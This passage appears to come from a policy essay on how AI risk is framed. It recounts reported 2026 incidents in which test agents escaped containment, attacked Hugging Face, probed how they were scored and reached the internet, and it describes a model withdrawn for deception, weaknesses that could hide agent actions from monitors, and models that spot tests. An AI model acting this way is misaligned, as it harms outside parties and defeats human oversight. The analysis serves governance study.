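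The article also argues that the bargain is a poor one even as a way to compete. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in the thirteen months to early 2025. If a lead lasts only months, a country that gives up its safety rules to gain one loses them permanently for a few months' advantage. This also counts against Aschenbrenner, who wanted a lead of years so that some of that time could be used for safety.

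### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

People who use the risk frame can also lose sight of the danger if they let those who create a risk decide how much of it is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have made this decision themselves. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, and their main concern is military AI.

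Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis, held that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life, and a design target a thousand times lower. AI has no agreed limit of this kind. A hypothetical 1 per cent yearly chance of an irreversible loss of control would, if such a loss killed everyone, put each person's risk at 100 times Starr's upper limit.

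Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how developers use engineering terms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a safety target set in advance. They complain that in Google DeepMind's framework, the safety case helps to set the target. Other developers promise that a model will not try to "undermine" safety measures or cause a "catastrophe", but they don't define either word or give a number. Readers who know the terms from aviation or defence may assume that the developers' claims are more rigorous than they are.

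The complaint about who decides is hard to answer, and it applies to the law as well. Under the EU Code, developers are supposed to stop if a risk is unacceptable, but they write the criteria for that themselves. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* suggests interpreting the Act's "acceptable residual risk" using the safety-engineering principle of reducing a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators could then ask why a company had left out a safeguard that others had managed to adopt. In a race, though, a month of testing is a bigger setback, so a company could claim that less and less was practicable.

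Their preferred remedy, numerical thresholds, suits misalignment less well. Engineers rate safety equipment on a scale whose top level allows a failure between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times that people need it. To be 95 per cent confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 times, testers need a run of n trials without a single failure, where:

(1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000.

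That is feasible for a valve, but if a model can tell a test from real use, 30,000 clean results might show only that it recognised the tests. Khlaaf and Myers West regard such behaviour as speculative and blame talk of existential risk and an arms race for the weakened standards. A regulator who fully adopted their view would have better data on ordinary failures but might never look for a system that was hiding its aims.

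### How a competitor can enter a risk framework

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer changing its risk tolerance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on safety roadmaps and published risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

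Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

This is a serious argument, but it needs an extra premise. In the earlier example of two equally dangerous projects, stopping one cuts the combined yearly risk from about 2 per cent to 1 per cent even if the other continues. A lone pause fails to help only if it makes the remaining developers more dangerous, or if the careful developer was making them safer by at least as much as its own project added to the risk. Either may be true of Anthropic, but the company is badly placed to judge because its revenue depends on continuing.

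OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the adjustment publicly, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In both frameworks, the AI is still the source of harm, and the developer has duties and monitors its own models. But how much a developer must do now depends partly on what a competitor does. That competitor may also be based in San Francisco, so this has little to do with national security. Attention can shift towards a rival within a risk framework, without any language about enemies.

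The EU Code requires signatories to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and it makes no exception for pressure from competitors. A signatory that went ahead because a rival was close behind would have to defend the risk as acceptable in itself, though it could try to do so by rewriting its criteria.

### Frames and interests

Interests alone could explain much of this, if each government chose the language that suited what it already wanted to do. The Code's chairs named three models as examples of what it covers, and all three come from American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), so Europe can regulate frontier AI strictly with less harm to its own industry. The American government expects military and economic power from AI, and it speaks of a race. California doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since it is home to most of the leading developers and regulated them anyway, though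 less strictly than Europe did.

Frames and interests usually change together, so observing more policies of the same kind will not show how much the frame contributes. The American institute got its new name and tasks after a change of president, and nobody can tell what its tasks would have been under the old name. Britain comes closer to a useful comparison because the same government was in office before and after it changed the institute's name and priorities. Research on loss of control continued, so the label seems to have mattered less there than ministers' willingness to keep funding the work.

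Anthropic is close to the opposite case, a developer that kept the language of risk throughout and still gave up its firmest commitment, citing its competitors. If the company had instead spent those years describing its own models as a threat to human survival that justified emergency measures, its staff, customers and regulators might have made the commitment harder to drop, or the government might have taken over the work and raced faster. The case therefore does not show that competition matters more than framing.

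## How governments and companies responded when AI agents exceeded their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. No rival state took part in the attack, so the responses are a good test of whether people stay focused on an AI system when it has clearly caused the harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). According to early reports, including one in Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. But METR, which investigated afterwards, thought they were mainly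 trying to find out how the scoring worked.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It knew the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but not whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

The agents were misaligned in a narrow sense, because they pursued a good result by means that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI said they had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incident was arguably a loss of control under the European Union's definition, but probably only a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, since Hugging Face contained it.

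The five days before OpenAI came forward resemble the first turn of RAND's game, when players could still mistakenly blame China. Hugging Face identified the attacker as an AI agent from the start, which made that mistake less likely. But foreign governments can also run autonomous agents, so people might have suspected one if OpenAI had stayed silent longer.

Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

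### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI explained its first response on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its research systems and monitored many more of its models' actions.

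The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. If it detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff who wanted to continue had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. Otherwise, they were supposed to pause the activity.

OpenAI's statement follows the risk frame closely. It discusses risks, safeguards and evidence, and names no rival country. OpenAI used the language of a race when it wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead", but the race is against the models' growing capabilities. OpenAI also expected its models to do most of its security work soon, including "defending against other models". It therefore treated an AI system as a possible adversary, but did not call for emergency powers.

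The safeguards failed again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training.

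This is how risk management should work, with each failure leading to repairs. It works only if people can survive the failures, and OpenAI needed at least two attempts here to keep its agents off the internet.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed its internal systems and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

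In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what a user had authorised. According to thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. Attention still stayed on the model because the company had tested for misalignment and acted on the result.

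In August, Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks, which fits the pattern at OpenAI. It also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay is therefore weak evidence about how companies respond to incidents.

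### A call for safety cases

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. They include removing training tasks that reward cheating, checking whether models recognise that someone is testing them, and storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter. The company hoped to eventually write a full safety case for its training.

This response addressed misalignment more directly than any other in 2026. A developer that followed the guidelines would examine the goals a model had learned as well as what it could access. But the guidelines covered only one stage of training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that the unpredictable results of each advance in AI made it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

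By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to earlier frameworks still applies, because OpenAI itself judges whether its evidence is good enough.

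More evidence might not always have changed OpenAI's decisions. Before the July attack, the company had failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *The New York Times* reported in September that executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months earlier.

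### Who should set the pace

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors that don't. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the industry, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

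The signatories were mainly worried about AI systems that automate AI research. They asked for the means to slow down later, not for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow down alone. On this argument, rivalry is one of the conditions behind the danger, as in the risk frame. The letter's timing does not show that the attack prompted it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum for a slowdown to a whole summer of rapid advances.

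OpenAI's pauses are a partial counterexample to the claim that nobody can slow down alone. The company stopped some of its most valuable work twice in two months without waiting for its competitors. But the pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and it released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, between them. Such short pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the subject on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

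Amodei had written differently about China in January. He wanted to deny it advanced chips and argued that "there is no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The two essays can be consistent, since a government might find it easier to slow its own companies if China were further behind. But they call for different work from officials, because only the evaluators would have to study AI models.

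By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders wanted limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control ...". *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

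The proposal's appeal to humanity's future sounds like macrosecuritization, but its measures are closer to riskification because the limits would be common standards that the industry could relax as safeguards improved. OpenAI also cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for every company to follow the same rules. In February, Anthropic had cited competition to explain why it would no longer promise to pause. The same pressure can therefore lead a company to weaken its own rules or to ask for rules that bind everyone.

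OpenAI suggested combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures. Because perplexity measures ability, regulators could use it to judge when to be careful, but not whether a model was hiding its aims.

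The proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits. Hours earlier, Amodei had published ideas for legislation on the pace of frontier development. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a standards body for early 2027. These efforts kept attention on AI systems, but most were still plans four months after the attack.

### The White House accord and the limits of self-policing

The American government had restricted some frontier models before the letter appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and offer it in restricted tiers.

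These measures were much stronger than anything the government did in response to the July attack, and they used a national security tool. Officials were restricting who could use GPT-5.6, but OpenAI later said that one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among the models behind the attack, which began inside the company's own test. A government focused on keeping a model from the wrong people may pay too little attention to what the model does before its release.

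The main federal response came on 29 September, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had begun to use "super intelligence" as his name for AI and that day ordered federal agencies to do the same. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
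- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

The accord also commits each company to ensuring that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The prohibited behavior matches the July attack almost exactly. By the four questions, the accord is about AI, because misbehaving models are the source of harm, developers have the duties, and success means that the technology behaves as intended.

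The accord's weakness is enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Each company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. The accord says that turning its steps into law later may make sense.

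In its accompanying statement, the White House celebrated the United States as the birthplace of AI and the country once again pushing the technological frontier forward. The statement did not mention that the accord followed a series of safety failures.

An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, could eventually have more legal force. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry concerns the companies' conduct, so it too is aimed at AI developers rather than a foreign state. According to press reports, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

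In June, a panel at a privacy conference in Dublin had discussed which AI failures might lead to regulation (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). One speaker said that the biggest event does not always produce new rules, because timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter. Another stressed that societies tolerate little harm to children. The Hugging Face attack mainly harmed a technology company, which may help explain why the accord remained voluntary and why Amodei was still proposing legislation at the end of November.

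### Talks with China and the refusal to brake

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade talks. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round.

Rivals who want to avoid a shared danger can use such a channel without trusting each other much. But it would have helped only to a limited extent in July, because OpenAI did not publicly identify its models as the attackers until eight days after the attack ended. Governments can only warn each other about incidents they know of, so the channel would work best alongside rules that require companies to report incidents quickly.

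US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out a broader purpose in November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also spoke of combining competition with responsible leadership, so he presented China as both a rival and a partner in risk management in the same speech.

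Trump switched between them more abruptly. On 26 September, the day after the White House announced his agreement with Xi (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he signed the accord on controlling AI models.

The two leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Pacific countries were holding a summit. Trump told the summit that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He claimed American leadership in the technology, but he argued against limits on the grounds that they could destroy its potential for prosperity. Weighing safety against growth in this way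 is closer to normal politics than to national securitization.

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had used similar words in October and proposed that the two countries discuss global rules. Both men spoke in terms of protecting humanity, but Chinese officials also use "AI safety" to mean political stability, so they may mean a different kind of control.

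Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That could prevent commanders from handing too much over to machines, one way of gradually losing control. It would do less to stop an agent that exceeds its instructions, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had authorised.

It is less clear whether the AI dialogue held its separate November round. In Shenzhen, the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days before they met, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and Beijing threatened to retaliate.

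Trade officials on both sides had arranged the first dialogue. They are less likely than defence ministries to treat the other country as an enemy. But they also bargain over tariffs, minerals and farm goods, so either government could suspend the AI talks to gain something in a trade dispute.

### Where attention went

The table applies the four questions to the main responses.

| Response in 2026 | Source of harm | Who bears the duties | What somebody monitors | What counts as success |
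|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses (August and September) | Its own models | OpenAI | Models' actions and possible escape routes | Enough safeguards to restart |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | AI research that speeds up beyond control | The US government and its partners | Progress at the frontier, with tools still to be developed | The ability to slow down |
| Amodei's essay (September) | Frontier AI that advances too fast | Developers, then governments | Work inside AI companies | A safer common pace |
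| OpenAI's guidelines (September) | Misaligned behaviour learned in training | Developers | Cheating, escape attempts and awareness of tests | Evidence that training is safe |
| White House accord (September) | Models that misbehave | Six American companies | Models' capabilities and alignment | Technology that behaves as intended |
| US–China channel and dialogue (from September) | Serious AI incidents | Both governments | Incidents that either side reports | Early warning and fewer misunderstandings |
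| OpenAI's proposed limits (November) | AI that surpasses human understanding | Developers | Capabilities, and how well people can monitor them | Humanity stays in control |

None of these responses names a foreign country as the source of harm. The companies focused on AI systems at least from July to the end of November, and their focus moved from repairing one company's test environment to limiting the whole industry. The federal government's focus was weaker. The government produced the accord in September, but within two months the president was campaigning against global limits and his officials were tightening export controls.

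Washington remained concerned about the danger from AI while competing with China. The chip restrictions began in 2022, and the government would probably have tightened them even without the attack on Hugging Face. After July, American and Chinese officials also began to discuss AI incidents, though the accord on AI models, unlike the chip restrictions, had no legal force.

Self-interest may also explain the companies' behaviour. OpenAI could hardly have blamed a rival once it knew that its own agents were responsible. It stressed that the agents had no malicious intent and that it was improving its safeguards, which was the description of the attack least likely to lead to punishment. Common limits would protect a company that had already paid for stricter precautions. Such interests can keep attention on AI as effectively as concern about misalignment, but they may not last if a competitor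 pulls ahead.

Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from the companies that caused them. The same few executives wrote the essays, signed the accord and would help to run the planned standards body, so the responses are not independent of each other. Everything happened within five months, under one American president, after incidents that people could contain.

The July attack was also an easy case because an American company's agents had attacked a company in the United States and the developer soon admitted it. It would be harder to respond if an agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital and its developer said nothing. Officials would then have to decide whether a misaligned AI or a foreign government was responsible, and they would have to contact Beijing through a channel that nobody had used in an emergency.
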